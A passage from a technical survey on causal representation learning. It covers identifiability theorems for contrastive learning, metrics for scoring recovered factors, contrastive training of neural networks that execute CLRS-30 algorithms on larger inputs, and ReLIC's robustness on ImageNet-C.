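In the second step of the causal argument, the ideal representation is content itself, which is a stronger requirement than stability. Invariance alone doesn't show that training has recovered all of the content and nothing else.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues give this goal a precise definition, block-identifiability. Write G for the process that generates a picture x = G(c, s) from content c and style s, and f for the encoder. The encoder block-identifies content if there is an invertible function h such that

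$$f(G(c, s)) = h(c) \quad \text{for all } c \text{ and } s.$$

Style doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the representation contains no information about style beyond what can be inferred from content. Because h is invertible, the representation also determines content exactly. Suppose content consists of an animal's size a and the darkness of its coat b. An encoder that outputs (a + b, a − b) block-identifies content, even though neither number is the size or the darkness. An encoder that outputs (a, a) loses the coat, and one that outputs (a, b + l), where l is the brightness of the light, mixes style into the representation.

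### Three theorems about recovering content

The theorems concern pairs of pictures, an original x and an augmented version x̃, which have the same content but differ in a random subset of the style variables. Content and style may be dependent, provided that content influences style and not the reverse. All three theorems make the following assumptions. (The paper refers to a fourth in two of them but never lists it.)

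- G is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse, so a picture determines its content and style exactly.
- Content and style vary continuously, and their joint density is positive almost everywhere.
- Every style variable changes in some of the pairs, and the variables that change together can move in any direction.

They also take the number of content variables, n, as known.

One theorem covers generative models. If a model with this structure reproduces the distribution of pairs exactly, inverting the model recovers content up to an invertible function. This is of limited use for photographs, because such models scale poorly to complex images. Another theorem uses an invertible encoder instead and asks for agreement only in the first n outputs:

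$$\min_f \; E\big[\lVert f(x)_{1:n} - f(\tilde x)_{1:n} \rVert^2\big].$$

An invertible encoder can't collapse, so it can be trained only for agreement between views. But the encoders in SimCLR and BYOL are not invertible, and making them invertible would severely restrict their architecture.

The theorem closest to ordinary practice drops that requirement. The encoder outputs n numbers between 0 and 1 and minimises

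$$L(f) = E\big[\lVert f(x) - f(\tilde x) \rVert^2\big] - H(f(x)),$$

where H is the differential entropy, a measure of how widely the outputs spread. On the n-dimensional unit cube, entropy has its maximum, zero, when the outputs are uniform. The loss therefore can't fall below zero. The proof has three steps:

1. Some encoder reaches zero. It replaces each content variable by its percentile, given the content variables before it. The percentiles are uniform on the cube, and they are the same for both views because content is.
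2. Every other encoder with zero loss must also give both views the same output, which rules out style. If the output depended on some style variable, it would steadily rise or fall over a small range of that variable. Pairs with one value in the upper half of this range and one in the lower half would get different outputs, and such pairs occur with positive probability.
3. Uniform outputs force the encoder to keep all of content. The encoder that outputs (a, a) puts every picture on the diagonal of the unit square, where the entropy is minus infinity. More generally, under the theorem's assumptions, a smooth function that turns the distribution of content into a uniform one has to be invertible.

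As the number of negatives grows, InfoNCE approaches a loss of this kind. Its numerator rewards agreement and its denominator estimates entropy. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore offer the theorem as an explanation of SimCLR's success, but they leave open whether a similar result holds for BYOL and SimSiam.

In this idealised setting, the theorem implies that adding ReLIC's penalty doesn't change which encoders are optimal, because an encoder at the minimum already has a penalty of zero. Any benefit from the penalty must come from its effect on training with limited data and imperfect optimisation, which the theorem doesn't cover.

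### What the simulation recovered

The simulation mentioned earlier, with five content and five style variables, tested this theorem. Von Kügelgen and colleagues drew both groups from normal distributions, turned them into observations with a random neural network, and trained an encoder with five outputs. Each style variable changed between views with probability 0.75, except in the simplest setting, where it always changed. Averaged over three random seeds, the R² for content (the share of variation explained) was at least 0.98 in every setting. Even linear regression reached 0.97, although the theorem allows any invertible distortion of content.

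Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, reran the simulation and added a setting in which content causes style but there are no other dependencies. They also built a version with two modalities (kinds of data, such as images and text), each with its own generating process and some variables of its own. Content scores stayed at 0.95 or above throughout. The R² for style, with a change probability of 0.75, was:

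| Dependence between variables | Original simulation | Rerun | Two modalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Within content and within style | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Content causes style | not tested | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Both of these | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

When content causes style, style is partly predictable from content alone. In the rerun where this is the only dependence, each style variable is a sum of the five content variables, weighted by random coefficients of variance 1, plus noise of variance 1. Averaged over the coefficients, content accounts for 78% of the variance in each style variable. An encoder that kept only content would therefore score about 0.78 on style, and the actual score was 0.79. The score with two modalities was higher, at 0.87, either because the random coefficients happened to be large or because the encoder also kept some style information.

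The style score is harder to justify in the row with dependence only within each group. Content and style are independent there, so an encoder that had isolated content would score zero. Von Kügelgen and colleagues explain that correlated content variables carry less separate information, so three outputs are nearly enough to encode them, and the encoder uses the other two for style because that raises entropy. They still count content as block-identified here, but their definition requires the encoder to recover all of content and only content, and this encoder recovers all of content plus some style.

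The encoder also captured style when it had more outputs than there were content variables. When it had fewer, it learned a mixture that left out some of the content. Nobody knows how many content variables a photograph has, and image encoders often output hundreds or thousands of numbers (2,048 for ReLIC), so we should expect their representations to include some style.

### Where the assumptions fail

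The proof assumes that the encoder is smooth and exactly minimizes the loss. Suppose content is a single variable c, uniform between 0 and 1, and the encoder outputs |2c − 1|. This output is uniform and the same for both views, so the loss is zero, yet the encoder gives the same output for c = 0.2 and c = 0.8. The theorem excludes this encoder only because its graph has a corner at c = 0.5. A ReLU network, which is piecewise linear, can produce that corner exactly, and a smooth network can approximate it with a loss arbitrarily close to zero. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that an encoder has kept all of content, much as a small penalty in invariant risk minimization didn't prove that a predictor had dropped style.

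The assumption of continuous variables also doesn't fit "cow or camel", which has two values. An encoder that kept only this variable would have two possible outputs, with a differential entropy of minus infinity, so the loss would push it to encode something else as well. Discrete variables also caused a problem when Daunhawer and colleagues trained encoders on rendered images and captions that share an object's shape and position. The image encoder mostly discarded information found only in the image, such as the object's rotation. But the text encoder's output predicted which of five phrasings a caption used with 48–80% accuracy, where guessing would give about 20%. They attributed this to phrasing being discrete.

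The process that generates the data isn't invertible whenever something hides the content. In the earlier example, many animals were distant or half hidden, so a picture often didn't contain enough information for any encoder to identify the animal.

The condition on style changes matters too because, under the theorem, anything that never changes is content. If an edit always rotates an object and shifts it sideways by the same number of units, the difference between its angle and position never changes, so an optimal encoder would keep that difference. The condition is easier to meet with pairs of augmented views than with pairs of an original and an augmented view. If an augmentation changes a given style variable half the time, that variable differs in 75% of the first kind of pair and 50% of the second.

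The theorem applies to the output that the loss compares, but later tasks usually use an earlier layer. In one experiment with rendered scenes, von Kügelgen and colleagues changed only the hues between views, so the object's position should have been preserved as content. Its position along one axis scored 0.15 in the final output but 0.88 in the layer before it, and they had no explanation for the difference.

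### More views, each showing less

Daunhawer and colleagues prove that contrastive learning still block-identifies content when two different processes generate the views, as with an image and its caption. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, allow any number of views, each depending on only some of the hidden variables. For example, an X-ray may show a broken bone, while an MRI scan shows damage to nearby tissue and a blood test shows an infection. Content then means the hidden variables shared by all views in a chosen set, so a variable can be content for one set and style for another.

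Their loss adds up the disagreement between all pairs of views and subtracts the entropy of each view's output. Minimizing it recovers the variables that all the views share, and comparing the results for different sets of views can isolate smaller groups of variables. Suppose view A depends on variables 1 to 5, view B on 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, and view C on 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. A and B share variables 1, 2, 3 and 5, while A and C share 1, 2, 3 and 4. The overlap of these two blocks isolates 1, 2 and 3. Variable 5 can also be isolated if it is independent of those three. LooC's multiple heads are similar, since the positive pairs for different heads share different properties.

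Four views form 11 sets of two or more, and training separate encoders for every set would take a lot of computation. In a second theorem, Yao and colleagues therefore use one encoder per view, with switches that select which of its outputs to compare for each set. Among the solutions with the lowest loss, they take the one that shares the most outputs. This removes the need to know the size of content, although the theorem still requires knowing the number of variables behind each view. The solution is hard to find with finite data, and they suggest treating the size of content as a setting to tune.

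*Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) recovers the variables that each subset of modalities shares. It lets shared variables influence private ones but not the reverse. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) proposes invariance as the common principle behind causal representation learning methods.

### Separating the factors within content

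Block-identifiability doesn't distinguish size and coat from their sum and difference. If both views always share all of the content, no amount of data can show which description is right. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) shows that augmentations can supply the missing information if they vary the content slightly in a controlled way.

Suppose, for example, that the designer draws a strength t for each source picture, records it, and randomly shifts an object's position in every view. The horizontal shifts have variance $e^{t}$ and the vertical shifts have variance $e^{2t}$. When t = 0, the variances are equal, so the sum of the two positions and their difference (horizontal minus vertical) are uncorrelated, as are the positions themselves. When t = 1, the variances are 2.7 and 7.4, and the sum and difference have a correlation of −0.46. When t = −1, the correlation is +0.46. Only the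 original, unmixed coordinates stay uncorrelated at every strength.

Smith proves a general version for content factors that are normally distributed and independent of one another, given the source picture. If the factors' variances respond differently to the recorded strengths, the data determine each factor up to order, scale and a constant shift. Factors whose variances respond alike remain mixed. The factors are no longer exactly invariant, since only each factor's average over the views of a picture is stable.

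In a test on simple images of white shapes, the augmentations shifted and resized the shapes. The encoder received the recorded strength of each augmentation but had to learn which of its outputs should respond to which strength. Smith scored the encoder by matching each learned coordinate with one factor and averaging their correlations. Letting the strengths vary between images raised this average from 0.84 to 0.93. The whole representation predicted the factors about as well as before, with R² falling from 0.88 to 0.85, so variation in strength mainly changed which coordinates carried the information. With the largest variation, the average correlation fell to 0.58 and R² to 0.39. That setting also produced much larger shifts, so the cause of the drop is unclear. The method requires augmentations that target known factors one at a time, and Smith didn't test it on natural images.

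### When pictures don't share all their content

All of this relies on pairs or larger groups of views known to share content. Timilsina and colleagues instead work with separate collections, such as photographs of men and photographs of women, in which no picture has a known counterpart. Their learner has to reproduce the distribution of each collection using a content distribution shared by all collections and a style distribution specific to that collection.

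The assumption that small changes in content and style move an image in perpendicular directions matters only for recovering style. Content can be recovered without it if the collections differ enough. For every set of content–style combinations that content alone doesn't define, such as cows on grass together with camels on sand, at least two collections must assign the set different probabilities. If the directions are only roughly perpendicular, the theorem still guarantees that content is recovered, but the learned style can contain traces of content.

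Natural pairs, such as neighbouring video frames, differ in realistic ways that artificial edits imitate poorly. But Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* that important properties often change within a pair. A car in one frame may have turned left or right by the next, and a method that rewards agreement tends to discard whatever it can't predict.

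Their remedy, AdaSSL, adds a variable r that describes how the second picture differs from the first, such as the direction in which the car turned. Training infers r from the pair. The method builds on the identity

$$I(f(x);\, f(x^+)) = I(f(x), r;\, f(x^+)) - I(r;\, f(x^+) \mid f(x)),$$

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and x⁺ is the second picture. The first term on the right rewards the encoder for predicting the second representation with the help of r. The second term penalises r for carrying too much, since otherwise r could simply copy the answer.

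Zhang and colleagues also prove that the uncertainty can't be the same everywhere if the encoder maps an unbounded flat space of causes onto a sphere, as it does in methods that normalise their outputs. The mapping stretches some regions more than others, so equal random changes in the causes produce unequal changes in the representation. On videos, their method preserved information about random accelerations that ordinary methods discarded, without classifying objects less accurately. But a bound on mutual information, unlike block-identifiability, doesn't establish which causes the encoder has recovered.

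### How to score recovery

Most of these experiments measure success with a single score, which can be misleading. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the common scores on artificial representations whose relation to the true factors they had fixed in advance.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with one coordinate and averages the absolute correlations, as in Smith's experiment. It can be high even when the representation has not recovered the factors. When the true factors were strongly correlated, a representation that mixed them all scored up to 0.97. A representation that kept only one factor out of ten scored 1.0, because MCC averages only over matched pairs. Pure noise scored 0.83 when it had half as many coordinates as there were samples, because the best of many random correlations is large by chance. Joshi and colleagues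 consider MCC unreliable once there is more than about one coordinate per ten samples.

Smith's result uses three coordinates and 2,000 pictures, so it seems to avoid the last of these problems. But studies of a pretrained language model with 4,096 coordinates and a few hundred samples far exceed the limit.

Another common score, DCI disentanglement, measures whether each coordinate helps predict only one factor. It can fall close to zero when the representation mixes the factors but preserves all their information, so a low score would be misleading for a block-identified representation. The score can also rise for mixed factors when the representation has many more coordinates than there are factors.

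R² was the most robust of the three. It stayed near zero for noise and, when the factors were independent, fell in proportion to the number of factors missing. But it can understate what a representation captures when several factors together determine another. In an electrical circuit, voltage is current times resistance, so a representation of current and resistance loses no information by omitting voltage, yet its R² is lower if the regression fails to learn the product.

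R² also suits block-identifiability because it doesn't depend on how the coordinates mix the factors. A high score for content is good evidence that the encoder has kept all of it. Showing that the encoder has kept nothing else is harder when style depends on content, as Yao and colleagues also warn. In a simulation, one can compare the encoder's score for style with how well the *true* content predicts style, as in the calculation that gave 0.78. One can also hold content fixed, change style and check whether the output changes, which tests the definition directly.

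Both checks require the true causes, which ordinary photographs don't provide. For *CausalVerse*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) therefore built realistic simulated images and videos with known causes, in 24 kinds of scene that include traffic, robots and people indoors. The number of hidden variables ranges from 3 to 129. They tested representative methods on these data and concluded that causal representation learning remains hard to apply in practice, particularly to complex visual scenes.

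## A test case: neural networks that execute algorithms on larger inputs

Algorithms are a cleaner test of the causal argument than ordinary photographs, whose true causes nobody can list. An algorithm's code shows exactly what each step depends on, so we can tell which part of an input a step ignores and change that part without guessing.

### The benchmark and its hints

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) introduced CLRS-30, a benchmark covering 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. Given an input, such as a list of numbers to sort, a network has to reproduce the algorithm's output. The benchmark encodes every task as a graph. For sorting, each number is a node, and the output is a pointer from each node to the one before it in sorted order. The score is roughly the share of pointers the network gets right.

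All sorting algorithms give the same output, so the benchmark also records *hints*, the intermediate states that distinguish one algorithm from another. Insertion sort, for example, takes each number in turn and slots it into place among the numbers before it. It turns [5, 2, 4, 3, 1] into [2, 5, 4, 3, 1], then [2, 4, 5, 3, 1], then [2, 3, 4, 5, 1] and finally [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The hints include each of these orders and the positions the algorithm is working on.

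In the usual set-up, a network applies the same computation at each step, predicts the hints, and feeds its predictions into the next step. Training compares these predictions with the true hints. During testing, the network doesn't receive the hints, but their number still determines how many steps it runs.

The standard training set has 1,000 inputs with 16 nodes each, and the test inputs have 64 nodes each. A real algorithm is correct at both sizes. One of the first networks that Veličković and colleagues tested scored over 90% on nearly all tasks with new 16-node inputs, but averaged 45% at 64 nodes. The best of their networks averaged 51%.

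### What determines the next step

Bevilacqua and colleagues trace this failure to parts of the input that should not matter. Their causal graph describes the state $X_t$ of the algorithm at step t, which consists of a part $C_t$ that determines the next step and a part $S_t$ that can change freely. An index $I_t$ picks out one node or pair of nodes, and $Y_{t+1}$ is the value of the hint there after the step:

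$$S_t \rightarrow X_t \leftarrow C_t \rightarrow Y_{t+1} \leftarrow I_t$$

(Their own letters are the other way round, with c for the part that can change and s for the part that must stay stable.) As in the graph for photographs, no arrow leads from style to the target, so for a given index

$$P^{do(S_t=s)}(Y_{t+1} \mid C_t) = P^{do(S_t=s')}(Y_{t+1} \mid C_t).$$

Content and style are literal parts of the state, so the network can always recover both, an assumption that was doubtful for photographs. Unlike in photographs, the division between them changes from step to step. A number that is irrelevant now may be one of the two that the algorithm compares next, so a network that discarded style would lose most of the list. The method therefore requires invariance only in the representation of an individual hint, $f(X_t, I_t)$.

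The earlier bubble-sort example shows how the division shifts:

| Input | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 1, 3] | 2 and 1, swap | 2 and 3, keep | 1 and 2, keep |
| [2, 1, 5, 3] | 2 and 1, swap | 2 and 5, keep | 5 and 3, swap |
| [2, 1, 3, 5] | 2 and 1, swap | 2 and 3, keep | 3 and 5, keep |
| [2, 5, 1, 3] | 2 and 5, keep | 5 and 1, swap | 5 and 3, swap |

Adding the 5 at the end leaves the first two steps unchanged. By the third step, the algorithm has finished its first pass through [2, 1, 3] and starts again from the left, but on [2, 1, 3, 5] it still has to process the 5. So an added number that is irrelevant at one step can become relevant two steps later.

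### Building larger inputs

For each training input, the method picks a random step and constructs a larger input on which the algorithm should behave identically up to that step. It uses the two inputs as a pair for every step up to that point. It doesn't run the algorithm on the larger input, because the construction is supposed to guarantee the same behaviour.

Depth-first search explores a graph by moving to the unvisited neighbour with the smallest number, and backtracks when there is none. Suppose it is about to enter node 4 from node 2. The augmentation adds new nodes with higher numbers, links them to one another at random, and connects them to the original graph only through node 4. The search cannot reach them before it enters node 4, so every step up to that point stays the same. For algorithms that find shortest paths or spanning trees (the cheapest sets of edges connecting all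 nodes), the augmentation adds a group of nodes with no link to the original graph. For sorting and searching, it appends numbers to the end of the list.

The augmented inputs have at most one node more than the largest training input. The network therefore never trains on inputs close to 64 nodes, and any invariance it learns from small additions has to extend to much larger ones.

### Contrasting hints within a graph

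In ReLIC, the wrong candidates are other photographs. Here they are other hints in the same graph. In the depth-first search above, the correct parent of node 4 is node 2. The representation of the pair (4, 2) in the original graph should match that of (4, 2) in the larger graph, and differ from that of (4, u) for every other node u, including the new ones. For a state x, its enlarged version $x^a$ and a hint with index i, the loss is

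$$-\log \frac{\exp \phi\big(f(x, i), f(x^a, i)\big)}{\sum_{j \neq i} \exp \phi\big(f(x, i), f(x^a, j)\big)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL},$$

summed over hints, steps and inputs, with the roles of x and $x^a$ also reversed. The similarity φ is the one from ReLIC, divided by a temperature of 0.1, and KL is the same kind of penalty, with weight α = 1. (The denominator leaves out the correct hint, so this fraction can exceed one, unlike the probability in InfoNCE.) This loss replaces the usual one for predicting hints, while the network still learns the final output from labels.

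The proxy target is the identity of the individual hint, which refines the hint's next value. By the transfer theorem, invariance for the proxy carries over to the next step, provided the intervention doesn't affect the link between the two labels. Here, this condition means that the larger input must have the same next step.

Mitrovic and colleagues needed a proxy because they did not know the later tasks. Here the hints are known during training, so one could also penalise differences in the predicted hints directly. The theorem covers one step at a time, and it guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it completes 64 steps without an error about 53% of the time.

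### Results over three seeds

Bevilacqua and colleagues started from Triplet-GMPNN, a graph network in which nodes exchange messages. Their one other change was to add a pointer from node B to node A wherever a hint is a pointer from A to B, so each node also has information about which nodes point to it. They tested the loss on 17 algorithms, including most of those on which earlier networks did worse at larger sizes. The table shows selected scores at 64 nodes, averaged over three training runs. Strongly connected components are groups of nodes that can all reach one another, and Floyd–Warshall finds the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes.

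| Method | Heapsort | Insertion sort | Strongly connected components | Floyd–Warshall | Binary search | Average of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 68.5% | 77.3% | 57.6% | 40.8% | 93.2% | 83.2% |
| Baseline | 32.1% | 75.3% | 38.5% | 46.5% | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Baseline with reversed pointers | 49.1% | 87.2% | 31.4% | 46.3% | 50.4% | 80.4% |
| Hint-ReLIC without reversed pointers | 77.2% | 67.8% | 81.4% | 57.4% | 86.7% | 85.4% |
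| Hint-ReLIC without the penalty | 89.4% | 95.1% | 75.8% | 71.4% | 87.5% | 92.3% |
| Hint-ReLIC | 95.2% | 92.7% | 76.8% | 72.2% | 89.7% | 93.0% |

The score for heapsort nearly tripled, from 32.1% to 95.2%. Reversed pointers alone accounted for 17 of these 63 points, and the new loss alone would give 45. On insertion sort, the loss seems to help only with reversed pointers, since without them it scored below the baseline, though the results varied a lot between runs. On depth-first search, reversed pointers alone raised the score from 39.7% to 100%, so the loss could not improve it further.

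Ordinary training on hints was worse on average than ignoring them. Training with Hint-ReLIC is better on average than ignoring hints, but not for every algorithm. Binary search works better without hints, at 93.2% against 89.7%, as does breadth-first search by a small margin.

### Whether irrelevant changes explain the gains

The theoretical result of Bevilacqua and colleagues requires the divergence penalty, but adding it to the loss raised the average score by only 0.7 points. It improved 12 of the 17 scores and lowered five, with effects from +5.8 points on heapsort to −2.4 on insertion sort. They reply that the penalty may not always be needed in practice, which is reasonable because the contrastive term already rewards agreement between the original and the larger input. But then the results mostly support contrastive training on such pairs, which people could also justify without a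 causal graph.

The sorting results are harder to explain. The four sorting algorithms gained an average of 18 points over the baseline with reversed pointers, and the eleven graph algorithms gained 9. But insertion sort is the only one of the four for which appending numbers is an exact augmentation, because it doesn't use a number until it reaches it. The textbook's quicksort begins by comparing the other numbers with the last one in the list, so an appended number changes its first step. Heapsort first arranges the whole list into a tree, so it uses the appended numbers from the start. Yet heapsort gained 46 points over the same baseline, while insertion sort gained only 5.5, though insertion sort had less room to improve.

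Bevilacqua and colleagues acknowledge that these augmentations are inexact, but argue that the training teaches the network to ignore added numbers that play no part in the current step, because it reuses the trajectory of the original list. They also wanted simple augmentations that needed little engineering, and they expect more tailored ones to work better.

This reply changes what the augmentation represents. On the longer list, quicksort *would* use the appended number, so the number is content, but the loss trains the network to treat it as style. The same longer list could also appear as an ordinary training example with different correct hints. The condition on the link between the two labels therefore fails, so the transfer theorem doesn't apply. Something else must explain much of the gain in sorting. Perhaps the loss makes the hints' representations easier to tell apart.

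The graph algorithms fit the causal explanation better. Their augmentations are exact, and the gains over the same baseline were 45 points for strongly connected components and 26 for Floyd–Warshall. But even for these algorithms, none of the comparisons includes a baseline trained on the larger inputs with ordinary hint supervision, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the new loss and how much from the additional data.

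### What the networks compute

The causal graph describes the algorithm, but a network trained on the algorithm's hints may compute something else. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained the benchmark's standard network on insertion sort and decoded its answer after every step. After four steps, the network's state already contained the fully sorted order for 32 of 64 lists of length 16, although insertion sort finishes none of them before step 14. The loss on hints barely fell during training, while the loss on the output fell quickly.

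The division into content and style depends on the procedure. Bubble sort ignores most of the list at each step, but a network that sorts everything at once uses the whole list, so no number is irrelevant.

In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) therefore trained networks without hints. They object that somebody has to design hints for each algorithm, and that hints tie a network to a sequence of steps when it might do better working in parallel. They kept the part of the network that computes hints and feeds them back, but let it learn its own intermediate values. They also removed positional information when the output doesn't depend on it.

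Their contrastive term uses pairs of inputs on which *every* step is the same. The lists [2, 1, 3] and [40, 7, 90] have the same relative order, so any algorithm that sorts by comparing numbers takes the same steps on both. The exact values are style at every step, so building the pairs doesn't require knowing which numbers matter when. Unlike in Hint-ReLIC, both inputs have the same size.

This term raised their network's sorting score from 90.7% to 98.7%, while Hint-ReLIC scored 92.7% to 95.2% on the four sorting algorithms. So teaching a network to ignore appended numbers isn't necessary for sorting longer lists well. The result is still good evidence for the broader causal idea, since the term enforces invariance to something that really is irrelevant. The choice of edges in a minimum spanning tree also depends only on the order of the edge weights, but the term changed those scores by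 half a point or less. Hint-ReLIC was also well ahead on Floyd–Warshall, at 72.2% against 42.2%, and on strongly connected components, at 76.8% against 66.4%.

### Building the invariance into the network

All of these losses encourage invariance without guaranteeing it. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, changed the network so that most irrelevant information can't affect a step. Every node is in one of a small number of states and receives a message from exactly one neighbour. Numbers such as edge weights stay outside the states and only help to select that neighbour. A node's next state then depends on its current state and one message, whatever the size of the graph. There are few enough combinations that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could check them all, and this showed that their trained networks execute the algorithms correctly on graphs of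 any size.

The discrete networks were trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes and got perfect scores on six tasks, on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. On the benchmark's 64-node test of Prim's spanning-tree algorithm, the discrete network scored 100% and Hint-ReLIC scored 88.0%. Perfect scores matter because even a small error rate per node can leave a mistake in every graph. In breadth-first search on 1,600-node graphs, an ordinary graph network got 98.5% of nodes right but didn't get a single graph entirely right.

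The discrete networks depend on hints at every step. Without them, the networks never reached a perfect validation score even on breadth-first search. Mylonas and Spyropoulos built a similar network for insertion sort, trained it on lists of length 16, and got 100% at lengths 64 and 128. When they removed an extra training signal about the state of the algorithm's inner loop, the network failed even at length 16.

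#### Why learned invariance breaks at larger sizes

In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) uses a simple task to show how a network can look invariant in training and fail later. The network receives a set of items, each with a class and a priority, and has to name the class of the item with the highest priority. Class should not affect which item it picks. Networks trained on sets of 5 to 16 items learned a score that rose with priority but also shifted with class, by 0.2% to 0.6% of the priority range.

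If priorities are spread evenly, the top two of 16 items differ by about 0.059 on average, so a shift of 0.003 rarely changes the answer. With 4,096 items, the top two differ by only about 0.00025, so the same shift often changes the answer. At that size the networks were right only 36.3% of the time, even when they always chose the item with the highest score. A network that compared priorities directly, which rules out such a shift, never fell below 99.95% accuracy, even with 16,384 items. A small error on small inputs is therefore weak evidence of invariance on large ones.

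Errors can also build up from step to step when a network carries a continuous state. In Mohsenvand's depth-first search, the correct parent scored about 15 higher than the best wrong one at the depths seen in training, but this margin fell to around zero deeper in the search. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) describes solutions that do well on small graphs but fail on larger ones because of the state the network carries between steps.

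### Where the scores stand

Progress on the full set of 30 tasks has been fast, and most of it has come from new architectures. According to *GraphIR* (2026), Triplet-GMPNN, the network underlying Hint-ReLIC, averages 76.0%, while an architecture found through a search guided by language models averages 89.2%. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) reports 88.4% with a self-supervised task that does nearly the opposite of Hint-ReLIC's. It trains the encoder to keep information rather than ignore it, by having it reconstruct the algorithm's state.

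*FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) reached 96.6%. Its network stores a vector for every pair of nodes and updates it using routes through each third node, as the Floyd–Warshall algorithm does. Removing hints improved most of its scores and helped on inputs of up to 256 nodes. Mohsenvand's network, which also works on pairs, averages 97.0% without hints when trained separately on each task and 97.2% when a single network is trained on all 30.

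High averages at 64 nodes don't show that a network will work at any size. The benchmark tests Bellman–Ford, a shortest-path algorithm, on graphs where the correct paths are only four to seven edges long. Mohsenvand's general network scored 77.3% on 256-node graphs with much longer paths.

A second version of this network uses numbers only by comparing them, so its answers provably stay the same under any change to the numbers that preserves the comparison results. Mohsenvand checked this on 41 trained models and more than five million answers, none of which changed. In the general network, the same kind of change altered up to 636 of 2,048 answers on Bellman–Ford. For 12 of the 30 tasks, the correct answer depends on the numbers only through comparisons. On nine of these, the comparison-only version made no errors on the standard test in any training run.

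This built-in invariance hurts performance when a task depends on more than order. For example, whether two line segments cross depends on the values of their coordinates. On this task, the comparison-only version scored 44.3% even when it also received the relevant product of coordinates, while the general network scored 99.3%.

Invariance also can't make up for cases missing from training. On strongly connected components, the comparison-only version scored 90.0% after standard training. Many of its errors involved components in which several nodes have incoming edges from the rest of the graph. Such components are rare in small graphs, and training on graphs with more of them raised the score to 98.2%.

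## Robustness measured on images, and rival explanations

Nobody can list the true causes of a photograph, so Mitrovic and colleagues tested ReLIC more indirectly. They ran a standard linear evaluation on ImageNet, then measured the same classifier's accuracy on corrupted photographs and on artworks, neither of which were in the training data. If ReLIC's representation captures content more closely than other methods' representations do, its classifier should lose less accuracy on these images.

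The methods barely differed on ordinary test photographs. ReLIC reached 70.3% accuracy and SimCLR 69.3% with a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 24 million parameters. With a slowly updated target encoder, ReLIC reached 74.8% and BYOL 74.3%. The same network trained on labels reached 76.5%.

### Damaged photographs

ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur, snow and heavy compression, to ImageNet photographs at five strengths each. Some kinds make pictures much harder to recognise than others, so the usual score divides a network's error rate on each kind by that of AlexNet, a much older network, and averages the results. A score of 100 matches AlexNet, and lower is better. For example, AlexNet gets 88.6% of the pictures with Gaussian noise wrong, so ReLIC's score of 67.8 on these means it gets about 60% wrong.

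The table averages the published scores within ImageNet-C's four groups. "Weather" includes changes of brightness, and "digital" includes changes of contrast.

| Method | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All 15 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 81.7 | 80.5 | 69.0 | 77.5 | 76.7 |
| SimCLR | 83.6 | 100.5 | 75.4 | 89.8 | 87.5 |
| ReLIC | 71.8 | 91.1 | 64.9 | 76.8 | 76.4 |
| BYOL | 69.3 | 85.7 | 61.7 | 71.6 | 72.3 |
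| ReLIC with target encoder | 66.2 | 84.0 | 60.7 | 71.3 | 70.8 |

ReLIC's 11-point lead over SimCLR is striking, given how close the two are on ordinary photographs. Its lead over BYOL is 1.5 points. ReLIC did better than BYOL on 13 of the 15 kinds of damage, but without repeated training runs it is hard to know whether so small a gap would remain after retraining.

Without a target encoder, ReLIC only ties with supervised training, but it starts from a lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, so its accuracy falls less. A second score measures this fall by dividing the *increase* in error by AlexNet's increase. ReLIC scores 87.7, supervised training 105.0 and SimCLR 111.9. This score needs some care, because a classifier that always gives the same answer would get a perfect zero, since its error never increases.

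### Damage that resembles the augmentations

The causal argument also implies that, if augmentations stand in for interventions on style, penalising disagreement between them should help most with the changes they imitate. ReLIC's augmentations include random changes of brightness and contrast, greyscale, Gaussian blur and solarisation (inverting bright pixels), but none of them adds noise.

The scores don't follow this pattern. ReLIC did better than supervised training on contrast, as expected, scoring 46.9 against 71. But it did slightly worse on brightness, at 60.2 against 57, and all the self-supervised networks did worse on average than the supervised one on blur, although all of them had trained on blurred pictures. The blurs in ImageNet-C imitate defocus, frosted glass, motion and zooming, so training on a mild Gaussian blur may be poor preparation for them. On noise, which no augmentation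 resembles, ReLIC beat supervised training by ten points.

The comparison between ReLIC and SimCLR is more informative, because both use the same augmentations. ReLIC leads by 11.8 points on noise, 9.4 on blur, 10.5 on weather and 13.0 on digital damage. On contrast, which the augmentations vary, it leads by 7.1, less than in any of the four groups. When ReLIC uses a target encoder, it leads BYOL by 3.2 points on noise and 0.2 on contrast. So ReLIC's improvement isn't concentrated on the styles that its augmentations vary.

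Perhaps the penalty makes the encoder smoother, which would help with small changes of any kind. The choice of classifier may also matter. Mitrovic and colleagues tried 72 combinations of training settings for the linear classifier and picked the one that did best on four further kinds of damage, including speckle noise and Gaussian blur. This selection favours classifiers that tolerate noise. If the supervised network did not go through the same selection, the comparison with it is somewhat unfair.

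### Artistic renditions

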